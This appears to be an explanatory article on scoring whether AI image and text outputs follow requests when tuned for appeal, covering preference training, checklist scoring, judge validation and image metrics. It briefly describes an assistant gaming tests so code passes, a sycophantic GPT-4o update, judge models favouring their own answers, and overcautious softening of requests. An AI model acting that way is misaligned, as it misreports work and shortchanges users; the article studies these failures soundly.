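# Measuring whether AI outputs still do what was asked when systems are tuned to please

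## What was asked, what pleases, and how the two come apart

Image generators, summarizers and chat assistants take a request in ordinary language and return a picture or a text. The companies that build them tune them to produce outputs people like. They train models on users' choices, add software that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it, and enter their systems in public rankings. An output that people like often does what they asked, but it may also omit, replace or weaken part of the request, or add something they didn't ask for. A count of likes will not show these departures, so measuring them requires separate scores for liking and compliance.

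Suppose someone asks an image generator for three apples on a bare wooden table. The picture has soft window light and a pleasingly blurred background, but only two apples. A clinic asks a summarizer to condense a drug trial for patients in three sentences and to mention the side effects. The summary is warm, readable, three sentences long and accurate in every claim, but it leaves out the side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, gives an example of a request to an assistant: a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. The book also prints a poem that the same model wrote without the instruction about the letter g. It opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides", and none of its sentences start with g. A user who had asked for the g's might enjoy this poem, but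 it wouldn't be what they asked for.

The *request* is what the user asked for, in the user's own words, before any system rewrites it. Its *requirements* are the separately checkable things it asks for or forbids. The first example has five: there are apples, there are three of them, there is a table, the table is made of wood, and nothing else is on it. *Fidelity* is how far an output meets the requirements. *Appeal* is how highly people, or models trained on people's choices, rate the output, for whatever reason. *Semantic drift* is a change in meaning between the request, or a source text, and what a system produces from it, in one step or several.

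One reason people like an output is that it does what they asked. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on an open image model, warns that users may stay dissatisfied with a detailed, attractive picture if the system has misread their intent. Appeal is therefore some evidence that an output did what was asked, but it is weak evidence because users have to notice a failure and mind it.

The words "before any system rewrites it" matter because a rewrite can change what the user asked for. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that a language model automatically revises the user's prompt before its image tool draws anything. In the sample, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter, makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a heartwarming style. A picture could match that revision exactly and still disappoint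 a user who wanted something deadpan, and an evaluator who scored it against the revision would miss the problem. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), a paper on prompt rewriting for image generators, uses a safer rule, under which the evaluator judges the picture against the original prompt and never sees the rewrite.

### Four kinds of departure

An output can depart from a request by *omission*, as when the trial summary drops the side effects, or by *addition*, as with the heartwarming style nobody asked for. It can also depart by *substitution*, replacing what was requested with something else. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on image generators that learn from their own failures, uses a checking model that records misses as substitutions, pairing the words of the prompt ("three apples") with what the picture shows ("two apples").

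*Softening* weakens a requirement without dropping it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's written rules for model behavior, says a model should generally deliver a roast when a user asks for one, despite a default policy against abuse. A model that answers with a few affectionate jokes has softened the request. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list delivering "a watered-down version of the task" without explanation among the failures of an overcautious assistant. Softening is probably the hardest of the four to check, because the output still includes something for every requirement.

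*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* instructs its rewriting model not to invent details, drop or contradict requirements, or turn a partial requirement into an absolute one, for example by changing "mostly blue" to "entirely blue". This last error is the reverse of softening, but it is simplest to count it as substitution because it replaces one strength of requirement with another.

Additions are harder to judge. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) gives working definitions for comparing an original prompt with an optimized one, and they don't count a compatible extra style or visual detail as drift. The heartwarming otter passes under these definitions but fails under the instructions in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, which ban invented scene details and generic style words. The more lenient definitions are also uneven about omissions. Removing an object or an attribute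 counts as drift, but dropping a number does not, provided the new prompt implies no different quantity. A rewrite that asks for "apples on a bare wooden table" would pass the count test even though the user wanted three.

Some leniency is reasonable because every picture includes light, background and texture that the prompt left open. A rule against all additions would therefore fail every picture. On the definitions above, an added detail that breaks no requirement is semantic drift without a loss of fidelity, and an evaluator should record it separately. Adding a vase to the bare table does reduce fidelity, because the request ruled it out.

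Repairing an output can also introduce drift. When a picture misses a requirement, a system may rewrite the prompt to stress that requirement and also reword the whole scene description. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* splits the effect of such a rewrite into the needed correction and "rewrite drift", the change caused by the rewording.

### Truth, source faithfulness and helpfulness

Three other qualities are easy to confuse with fidelity. Truth is how well an output matches the world. A user who asks for a rousing speech arguing that the Moon is hollow should get one, and it will be faithful to the request but false. An accurate lecture on lunar geology would not be what the user wanted. *Source faithfulness* applies to summaries and means that the source text supports the summary's claims. The clinic's summary is fully faithful in this sense. If the trial report had contained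 an error, a summary that repeated it could still be just as faithful to its source.

Helpfulness is broader than any of these. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish it from both naive instruction-following and pleasing the user, and one of their examples shows why anyone measuring fidelity needs to know the measurement's limits. A user asks an assistant to edit code "so the tests don't fail". The assistant could write code that recognizes the tests and forces them to pass. This would meet the request as worded but would almost certainly be useless to a person who wanted working code. If the assistant can't find a general solution, Askell and Carlsmith want it to say so.

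The example depends on the difference between what a request states and what a reader may reasonably infer from it. Askell and Carlsmith ask for a reading "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may welcome several, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. They want the reading to account for the user's immediate desires, final goals, and background standards that the user might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. OpenAI similarly distinguishes explicit instructions from defaults, which are the assistant's "best guess" where the user has expressed no preference.

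When measuring whether an output does what was asked, it makes sense to list stated requirements separately from inferred ones. Stated requirements come from the words of the request, and two careful readers should mostly agree on them. Inferred requirements are guesses about what the person wants, so careful readers will sometimes differ. The otter's scarf is a mild example of an inferred requirement. Most people would take the sentence to mean that the otter is wearing the scarf, as in OpenAI's sample revision, but the grammar also allows the cat to be using the scarf to hug the otter. A low score on a check that requires the otter to wear the scarf is therefore weaker evidence that the output departed from the request than a missing cat would be.

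### How appeal enters a system

Systems are usually tuned on comparisons, in which a person sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks one. Most popular image generators show several pictures at a time, and Lambert notes that the companies train on which one the user selects. The label "chosen" means only that the person preferred that output to the others on screen. All of them, including the chosen one, may have shown the wrong number of apples.

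To turn picks into scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each output a hidden score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives A about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero and a high one does not certify that an output is good.

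A *reward model* extends this to outputs that nobody has voted on. Developers take a language model, fit it with a final layer that outputs one number for a prompt x and an output y, and train it on the votes to make

−log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

as small as possible. If the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the voters' order. The reward model sees the prompt, so it can learn that voters care about obedience. Whether it does depends on the votes.

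Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as a teacher. The system under training answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can carry the system a long way from the competent model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for distance:

training reward = r(x, y) − λ · KL(π_new ‖ π_start).

Here π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the trained and the starting model give to each possible answer. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log π_new(y|x) − log π_start(y|x) over answers drawn from the trained model. It is large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for this divergence.

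The penalty contains no term for the request. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, which gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ). Training therefore multiplies the odds between any two answers by e raised to their difference in reward divided by λ. Suppose the starting model gives an answer that follows the request nine times as often as a prettier one that doesn't, the reward model scores the prettier one 1 point higher, and λ is 0.5. The odds then shift by a factor of e², about 7.4, from nine to one to roughly 1.2 to one. If the answer that follows the request had scored 1 point higher instead, the odds would have risen to about 66 to one. The penalty slows movement in either direction. Training too far against an imperfect reward model can also raise the reward score while real quality falls, which practitioners call over-optimization.

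Commercial systems mix several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors the company considers when setting rewards. It also describes adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for one update of GPT-4o.

Images can be made more appealing without training the generator, for example by rewriting the prompt or changing a style setting. *Boogu-Image-0.1* criticizes many prompt rewriters for producing overlong prompts full of redundant or invented detail. Its own rewriter is meant to translate the user's intent without enhancing it, and the paper claims that under this principle rewriting "can only help and never hurt". That seems too strong, because resolving an ambiguity takes a guess, and a wrong guess can produce a picture the user didn't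 ask for. Midjourney's *Stylize* page acknowledges the tradeoff in its style setting, which runs from 0 to 1000 with a default of 100. Low values keep the picture close to the prompt, while high values may make it more artistic but "could stray from the exact details of your prompt".

Public rankings let companies select models for their appeal. On the website Arena, people compare the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site fits the Bradley-Terry model to these votes to produce leaderboards for text, images and other categories. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, and votes can "directly influence which models move forward". Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site told users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. A developer who tests six variants this way and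 releases the favorite has selected for appeal, even though the selection involves no training.

### Reading a vote

Someone prefers picture A to picture B. Did they reward its looks or its obedience? Suppose, to keep things simple, that a voter's score is a weighted sum of the two:

r_A − r_B = w_looks · (difference in looks) + w_fidelity · (difference in fidelity).

One vote gives one bit of noisy information about the left-hand side, and the right-hand side has two unknown weights. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary groups of voters, with differences of one unit each way.

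| What the voters reward | Chance A wins if A is prettier and more faithful | Chance A wins if A is prettier and less faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only (weights 2 and 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Fidelity only (weights 0 and 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Both equally (weights 1 and 1) | 88% | 50% |

The three groups vote identically in the first kind of comparison, so even a million more votes on such pairs would leave the weights as uncertain as before. Distinguishing the groups requires pairs in which looks and fidelity vary separately. Even then, a single vote for the prettier, less faithful picture has several possible explanations. The voter may have noticed the missing apple and preferred the picture anyway, or may not have counted the apples.

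The usual preference data leave out information that might have helped distinguish answers that please from answers that do what was asked. Lambert describes projects that asked voters how strongly they preferred an answer, on an eight-point scale, and then reduced the rating to a win or loss for training. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a stock phrase that has spread through scientific papers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, they conjecture that a vote on one response can reward a phrase that works there but miss the harm it does when it recurs across a whole text. They also collect earlier findings that raters favor length, lists, bold text and agreement with the user's views, any of which can win a vote for an answer that doesn't do what was asked.

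Preference data can be built to distinguish answers that follow an instruction from those that don't. For requests like the goldfish poem, Lambert describes generating one answer with the instruction about the letter g and one without it, then labeling the first as chosen and keeping the full instruction in the prompt. The label is then based on compliance by design, although the two poems may still differ in charm.

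### Crowding out as a causal claim

*Crowding out* is a fall in fidelity caused by optimizing for appeal, measured against the same system before that optimization. Showing it requires testing one system before and after the optimization, with the same requests and scoring and nothing else changed. A beautiful picture with the wrong number of apples doesn't prove it, because the generator may have miscounted apples before it was trained on votes. Comparing a popular model with an unpopular one doesn't prove it either, because the two will also differ in size, training data and much else. If voters reject outputs for missing requirements often enough, training on their votes will raise fidelity instead.

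Real product updates tend to break the last condition, that nothing else changes. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. The thumbs signal is an obvious possible cause, and the company thinks user feedback likely amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. Sycophancy also differs from fidelity, since a model can flatter its user while meeting every requirement in the request.

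## Turning a request into checks and choosing a judge

A before-and-after test for crowding out needs a way to score fidelity, and the usual one is a list of yes/no questions. The *checklist score* is the share of a request's requirements that an output meets. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep the request in the user's own words.
2. Split it into yes/no questions, each about one requirement.
3. Mark which questions depend on others.
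4. Settle ambiguous and conflicting requirements.
5. Set weights.
6. Have a person or a *judge model* answer the questions for each output. A judge model is a language model, or a vision-language model that also reads images, used to assess outputs.

Evaluators should finish the first five steps before they look at any output, because someone who has already seen an attractive picture may write questions that it happens to pass.

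### Splitting the request

For a request such as "three red apples on a wooden table, no bowl", the evaluator saves the exact words and writes the questions from them, not from a system's rewrite.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out rules for splitting a prompt into questions. Each question should cover one fact, and together they should cover everything in the prompt and nothing else, without duplicates. "Are there red apples?" breaks the one-fact rule, since a "no" could mean that the apples are green or that there are no apples. Language models can do most of this splitting. On 30 prompts, experts found that 92.2% of the generated questions matched a human-annotated fact, and that the questions covered every annotated fact. One mismatch came from a prompt about giraffes in "their enclosure", for which the model generated a question about ownership of the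 enclosure, which a picture can't show.

A second pass can look for requirements that the questions miss. *Rubricon* (2026) includes instructions for a model to mark each requirement as covered, partly covered or uncovered by the existing questions. A question covers a requirement only if an output that violates the requirement would fail the question. A general question such as "Does the picture match the request?" therefore doesn't count as covering any requirement.

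It also helps to phrase every question so that "yes" means a pass, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) requires in its instructions for a model that scores images. For the apples, the question would be "Is the picture free of bowls?" instead of "Is there a bowl?"

### Questions that depend on other questions

Cho and colleagues noticed that image-reading models would answer that a picture had no motorcycle and then answer that the motorcycle was blue, so they had the judge skip any question whose premise had already failed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a benchmark of 310 long, demanding prompts from Arena's users. A language model turns each prompt into a graph of questions, usually starting with whether each object exists. A question about an object's color or number depends on that object existing, and a question about how two objects relate depends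 on both objects existing.

Each question q receives a value y_q, which is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if it answers no or "irrelevant". If a question fails, every question below it in the graph also gets 0, whatever the judge would have answered. The score is

s = (1/|Q|) Σ y_q,

where Q is the set of questions about fidelity and |Q| is their number. Ban and colleagues write separate questions about aesthetics and leave them out of this score.

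Suppose the system returns three red pears in a bowl on a wooden table. A lax judge correctly answers that there are no apples and that there is a bowl, but answers the other questions as if the pears were apples.

| Question | Depends on | Lax judge alone | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Are there exactly three apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Are the apples red? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
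| 4. Is there a table? | – | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the table wooden? | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Are the apples on the table? | 1 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Is the picture free of bowls? | – | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

A careful judge would have answered no to questions 2, 3 and 6 without the graph and reached the same 0.29. The rule protects against one kind of error, but it makes mistakes on parent questions lower the score more. If a judge wrongly answered no to question 1 for a perfect picture, the picture's score would fall from 1 to 3/7, or 0.43. The graph also can't help if the judge mistakes the pears for apples, because the picture then passes every question except the one about the bowl and scores 0.86.

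### Ambiguities, conflicts and weights

The evaluator should decide unclear points, such as whether "three apples" allows a fourth or whether a deep plate counts as a bowl, and write each decision into the question, as "exactly three" does above. Where two readings are both fair, the question should allow either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalog of faults in scoring guides, lists as a fault any strict demand that the prompt neither makes nor reasonably implies, because such demands penalize good answers.

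Ambiguity may matter little in a benchmark with clearly written prompts. For *UniGenBench++*, a test of image generators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three annotators audit 4,830 requirements. In 0.9% of cases the wording allowed both a stricter and a looser reading, and clarifying it changed no system's overall score by more than 0.08 points out of 100. But a language model wrote those prompts around the requirements they were meant to test, so real users' requests are probably less clear.

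Some requests contain conflicting requirements. An ordinary picture can't satisfy both parts of "a black-and-white photograph of a red apple", so asking a separate question about each part would keep every system below a perfect score. The evaluator can merge the two questions into one that accepts a picture meeting either requirement, or drop the request, but should do the same for every system.

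Then there are weights. A plain average looks neutral, but it gives more weight to whatever the user described in more detail. Four of the seven questions above concern the apples and only one concerns the bowl. A picture of three red apples in a bowl on a wooden table would score 6/7, or 0.86, although the user took the trouble to rule the bowl out. With a weight w_q on each question, the score becomes

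s_w = Σ w_q y_q / Σ w_q.

Giving the bowl question a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 lowers this picture's score to 6/9, or 0.67. Such a weight has no correct value, so it makes sense to publish the unweighted score too. A coarser alternative is a checklist template in *RubricBench* (2026), which separates essential criteria from optional ones, such as points of style. Missing an optional criterion makes an answer worse but doesn't make it fail. An evaluator could then also report how many outputs meet every essential criterion.

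### Scores and rankings

Ban and colleagues checked both the judge and the model that writes the questions. To test judges, they made one picture for each of 100 real prompts with the open image generator SD3-Medium and had one person answer all 1,810 resulting questions. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with that person 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B agreed 91.9%.

These results are good, but less impressive than they look. The person answered yes to 1,268 questions, no to 505 and "irrelevant" to 37, so a judge that always said yes would have been right about 70% of the time. A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was only about 5 points less accurate than the others, but it passed roughly half of the requirements that the person had failed. Anyone measuring omissions should therefore check what share of the failures a judge catches. Only one person answered the questions, so we can't tell how often a second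 person would have disagreed. Stronger image generators may also fail in subtler ways than SD3-Medium, which would make their outputs harder to judge.

For the other check, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro. The scores of all eleven systems fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. Ban and colleagues attribute the drop to GPT-5.4's longer lists, but length alone can't lower the share of questions passed, so the added questions must have been harder to pass. The systems' rankings on individual prompts were less consistent between the two lists, with an average correlation of 0.67.

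A score of 0.80 therefore means that the system passed 80% of the checks on one list, according to one judge, not that it does 80% of what users ask. Another reasonable list might have given 0.73. Rankings averaged over hundreds of prompts are more reliable. A before-and-after test should use the same list and the same version of the judge both times, because changing the list alone could produce a drop as large as the one under study.

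A little arithmetic shows why rankings can survive a poor judge. Let f be the true share of requirements that a system meets. Suppose the judge passes a share a of the requirements that are met and catches a share b of those that are not. Leaving dependencies aside, the expected score is

a·f + (1 − b)(1 − f).

Qwen3-VL-32B had a = 0.99 and b = 0.49. It would score a system with a true share of 0.85 at about 0.92, and a system with a true share of 0.60 at about 0.80. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 12, but the order stays the same. This holds only if a and b are the same for every system, and they differ when a judge favors some systems' outputs.

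### Validating the judge

Validating a judge starts with human answers to a sample of the same questions. Wang and colleagues used 1,200 items, each with a prompt, a picture and one requirement. Five annotators answered every item without knowing which system had made the picture or what the judge had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators' majority answer on 86% of items.

Raw agreement flatters a judge when most of the answers are yes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

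κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept the same overall rate of yes answers. Suppose a person marks 80 of 100 requirements as met, and the judge agrees on 73 of those and on 13 of the 20 failures. Then p_o is 0.86. Both raters say yes 80 times, so p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ = 0.18/0.32 = 0.56. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. A judge that always said yes would agree with the person 80% of the time but have a κ of 0.

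Two published checks show how much correcting for chance agreement matters. Gemini's 86% agreement in *UniGenBench++* corresponds to a kappa of 0.53. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a judge model decided whether replies broke given rules, 86.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.71. These figures imply chance agreement of about 70% in the first case and 54% in the second. For Ban and colleagues' 93.0% agreement, kappa would be about 0.83 if the judge said yes as often as the person did.

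A judge's kappa is easier to interpret next to the kappa between people. In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of humans had a kappa of 0.76, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. In *UniGenBench++*, a single annotator compared with the other four had a kappa of 0.78, well above Gemini's. Yet Gemini's ranking of ten image generators had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 despite a kappa of only 0.21, which is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

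A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on how the human reference is defined. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. An evaluator should choose the reference before seeing which one gives higher agreement. Wang and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 to 200 items were unreliable, and they suggest 600 to 800 for a comparison of ten systems.

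An evaluator who has a judge compare two outputs side by side should run each comparison in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, did this for 21 judge models and measured how far one position's share of wins departed from one half. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable of the judges tested for consistency, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so asking it again would only have reproduced its bias. A checklist avoids this problem because the judge sees one output at a time, though it would still be sensible to shuffle the questions and see whether the answers change.

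Labels and style can also sway a judge. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, padded one of two summaries with redundant text and measured how far verdicts shifted toward the padded one. With a plain prompt, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points. Asking the judge to work through criteria such as accuracy and fluency raised it to 9 to 14 points. When the judge had to quote its evidence and then score from those quotes alone, the shift was at most 2 points. The experiment used five small open models and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is easy to hide the systems' names and have the judge point to its evidence before it answers.

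### Judges and their own outputs

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges can favor their own answers even on yes/no questions with objective answers. They used requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas", and counted how often each judge passed a requirement that an answer had failed. A judge with no self-preference would do this equally often for its own answers and for those of unrelated models. On a set of writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges did it more often for their own answers, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, the effect was much larger for some judges. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models.

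Part of that could reflect skill, since a better programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Criteria that penalize an answer when they are true made self-preference worse, which is another reason to phrase questions so that "yes" is a pass.

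*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the systems' names from judges removed only about 8% of the bias, and that judges favored answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from several families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The safest choice is a judge from a company that made none of the systems under test. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), a study of image generators, used Claude Opus 5 for its main results for this reason.

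*Arena-T2I Hard* does not follow this rule. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges its ranking, and four of the eleven systems are Google's, including the one in first place. The check with GPT-5.4 changed the question writer but kept the same judge. The evidence of self-preference comes from models judging text, and it may not extend to a language model judging pictures from a separate image generator. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 both write new prompts and judge the pictures, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with their original, Gemini-based one, which is somewhat reassuring. Rerunning *Arena-T2I Hard* with an outside judge would be a more direct test.

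### What the list leaves out

A list of questions drawn from the request can't cover things nobody thought to mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a picture requested as "a bowl of apples" that also contains oranges. The picture could pass every question about the bowl and the apples.

One remedy is to write extra questions after seeing the picture. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), a model looks at the prompt and the picture and goes through seven fixed types of failure, including invented objects and broken "no X" instructions. It writes a criterion for each type that might apply, with a penalty from 1 to 10. This breaks the rule about finishing the questions first, although the fixed types limit how far the model can tailor them to the picture. Since each picture gets its own list, and some of the types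 concern lighting or anatomy, the results should be counted separately from the checklist score.

The request for "no bowl" may itself make a bowl more likely to appear, because it mentions one. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* studies this kind of failure and includes a control in which the evaluator replaces the unwanted object's name with a blank, generates new pictures and counts how often the object still appears. If bowls appeared in 30% of pictures with the original wording and in 10% with the blank, the mention would account for about 20 percentage points.

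Tone and purpose need their own questions. The *RubricBench* template turns a request for a professional tone into a check for casual, informal or slang language, which is easier to answer consistently than "Is the tone right?" For a roast that may be too gentle, the evaluator could ask whether any joke concerns something its target would rather not hear. To check the purpose of the clinic's trial summary, the evaluator could ask whether a patient who read nothing else could name the side effects. Many of these questions test inferred requirements, so more than one person should answer them. Wang and colleagues found that their judge was least accurate on the kinds of requirement people disagreed about most.

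## Scoring an image against its prompt

The latest way to score an image against its prompt is to have a judge model answer a long checklist about it. Papers still report older measures, some of which now give badly misleading results, so it helps to know what each measure computes.

### Similarity scores and object detectors

Hessel and colleagues introduced CLIPScore in 2021. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training pushed the embeddings of matching pairs to point in similar directions. The score for a picture I and a prompt p is

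CLIPScore(I, p) = 2.5 · max(cos(E_I, E_p), 0),

where E_I and E_p are the two embeddings and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosines rarely exceed 0.4. A cosine of 0.32 gives a score of 0.80.

CLIPScore takes very little compute, since it needs only one pass through two fairly small networks. But a single score doesn't show which requirement failed, and CLIP is better at detecting which things a prompt mentions than how they go together. For the prompt "a brown dog and a black cat", a picture of a black dog and a brown cat may score almost as well as a correct one. CLIP also processes at most 77 tokens, or word fragments, and ignores the rest of a longer prompt. PickScore, a later model built on CLIP, was trained on people's choices between pictures, so it is better treated as a measure of appeal.

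GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the overall similarity score with explicit checks. Its 553 short prompts ask for one or two everyday objects, sometimes with a color, a position or a count from two to four. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in the picture, and a program counts them. CLIP classifies the color of each object with the background masked out, and the program compares the boxes around the objects to check whether one is above or to the left of another. Evaluators can run all of this on their own computers and trace a failure to a particular check.

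The checks are only as reliable as the detector and the rules. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, note that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *DynEval*, note that detectors often misjudge artistic styles that were rare or absent in their training data. Still, when GenEval came out, its results matched human judgments on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. It became a standard test for new image generators.

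### How GenEval went stale

Kamath and colleagues checked whether that agreement had lasted. They ran GenEval's prompts through eight generators released since 2022 and had three people judge every picture. The annotators said whether the picture matched the prompt and, separately, whether the objects were well formed. Only the first answer counted, and the second question was meant to help annotators judge the match without being swayed by how the picture looked. The table gives the percentage scores without prompt rewriting, with the older Stable Diffusion series first.

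| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on this test. The errors also change the ranking, since GenEval puts Gemini, which people ranked first, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel.

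GenEval failed about 24.6% of Gemini's pictures, but people failed only 6.9%. Even if GenEval's failures included every picture that people rejected, people accepted the rest, which made up about 17.7% of all the pictures. So at least about 72% of GenEval's failures were wrong.

Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*. GenEval stayed the same, but generators began to produce pictures unlike those its detector and CLIP had been trained on. The drift also hid that the test had become too easy. When a language model expanded the prompts first, people accepted 94.8% to 96.7% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators. GenEval scored the same four between 79.6 and 87.2, which made them appear to have plenty of room to improve.

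### Generated questions

A detector can't tell whether a jacket looks worn or whether a dog is chasing a ball. *TIFA* (2023) handles a wider range of requirements by having a language model write questions from the prompt, together with the expected answers. A vision model then answers the questions from the picture. With N questions, expected answers a_i and the vision model's answers â_i, the score is

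TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[â_i = a_i],

where 1[...] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The paper came with 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions, or about six per prompt. It found that the generators of the time were good at common objects, animals and colors, but struggled to combine several objects, to place them correctly and to give each one the right activity.

A vision model must answer several questions about each picture, although the same questions can be reused for every system. The language model that writes the questions may also leave out a requirement, which is more likely with complex prompts. Cho and colleagues designed the Davidsonian Scene Graph to address weaknesses of this kind, with rules for splitting a prompt and links between dependent questions. The question-based method is still useful, but the models that first ran it are dated. TIFA used GPT-3 to write questions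 and two small vision models, mPLUG and BLIP-2, to answer them, and a current evaluator would replace all three.

### The probability of "yes"

VQAScore (Lin and colleagues, 2024) does away with the list. It puts the whole prompt into one question and uses the probability that a vision-language model M gives to the answer "Yes":

VQAScore = P_M("Yes" | picture, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No.").

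If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 for one picture and 0.9 for another, the second ranks higher, although both would pass a plain yes/no check. This makes VQAScore useful for ranking many candidate pictures. It needs only one question per picture, but the evaluator must be able to read the model's probabilities, which is easiest with an open model. Marjit and colleagues note that it can miss small, local failures. A score of 0.4 also doesn't show whether the problem is a missing apple, a metal table or general uncertainty about the scene.

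Replacing a detector with a vision-language model doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of Qwen-VL, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version's scores matched human judgments well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. Some of that drop may be because newer generators make subtler mistakes. Either way, a judge validated on images from older generators needs to be checked again on images from newer ones.

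### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from templates, each with 3 to 10 "atoms" (objects, counts, attributes or relations). For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The vocabulary covers 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and counts from two to seven. Many combinations are odd, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

The benchmark's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, combines the two previous ideas. The templates that produce the prompt also produce one question per atom, so no requirement goes unasked. The judge model's contribution is then p_i, the probability it gives to the correct answer for atom i, in place of a plain right or wrong. Two averages summarize a prompt with N atoms:

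arithmetic mean = (p_1 + ... + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p_1 · ... · p_N)^(1/N).

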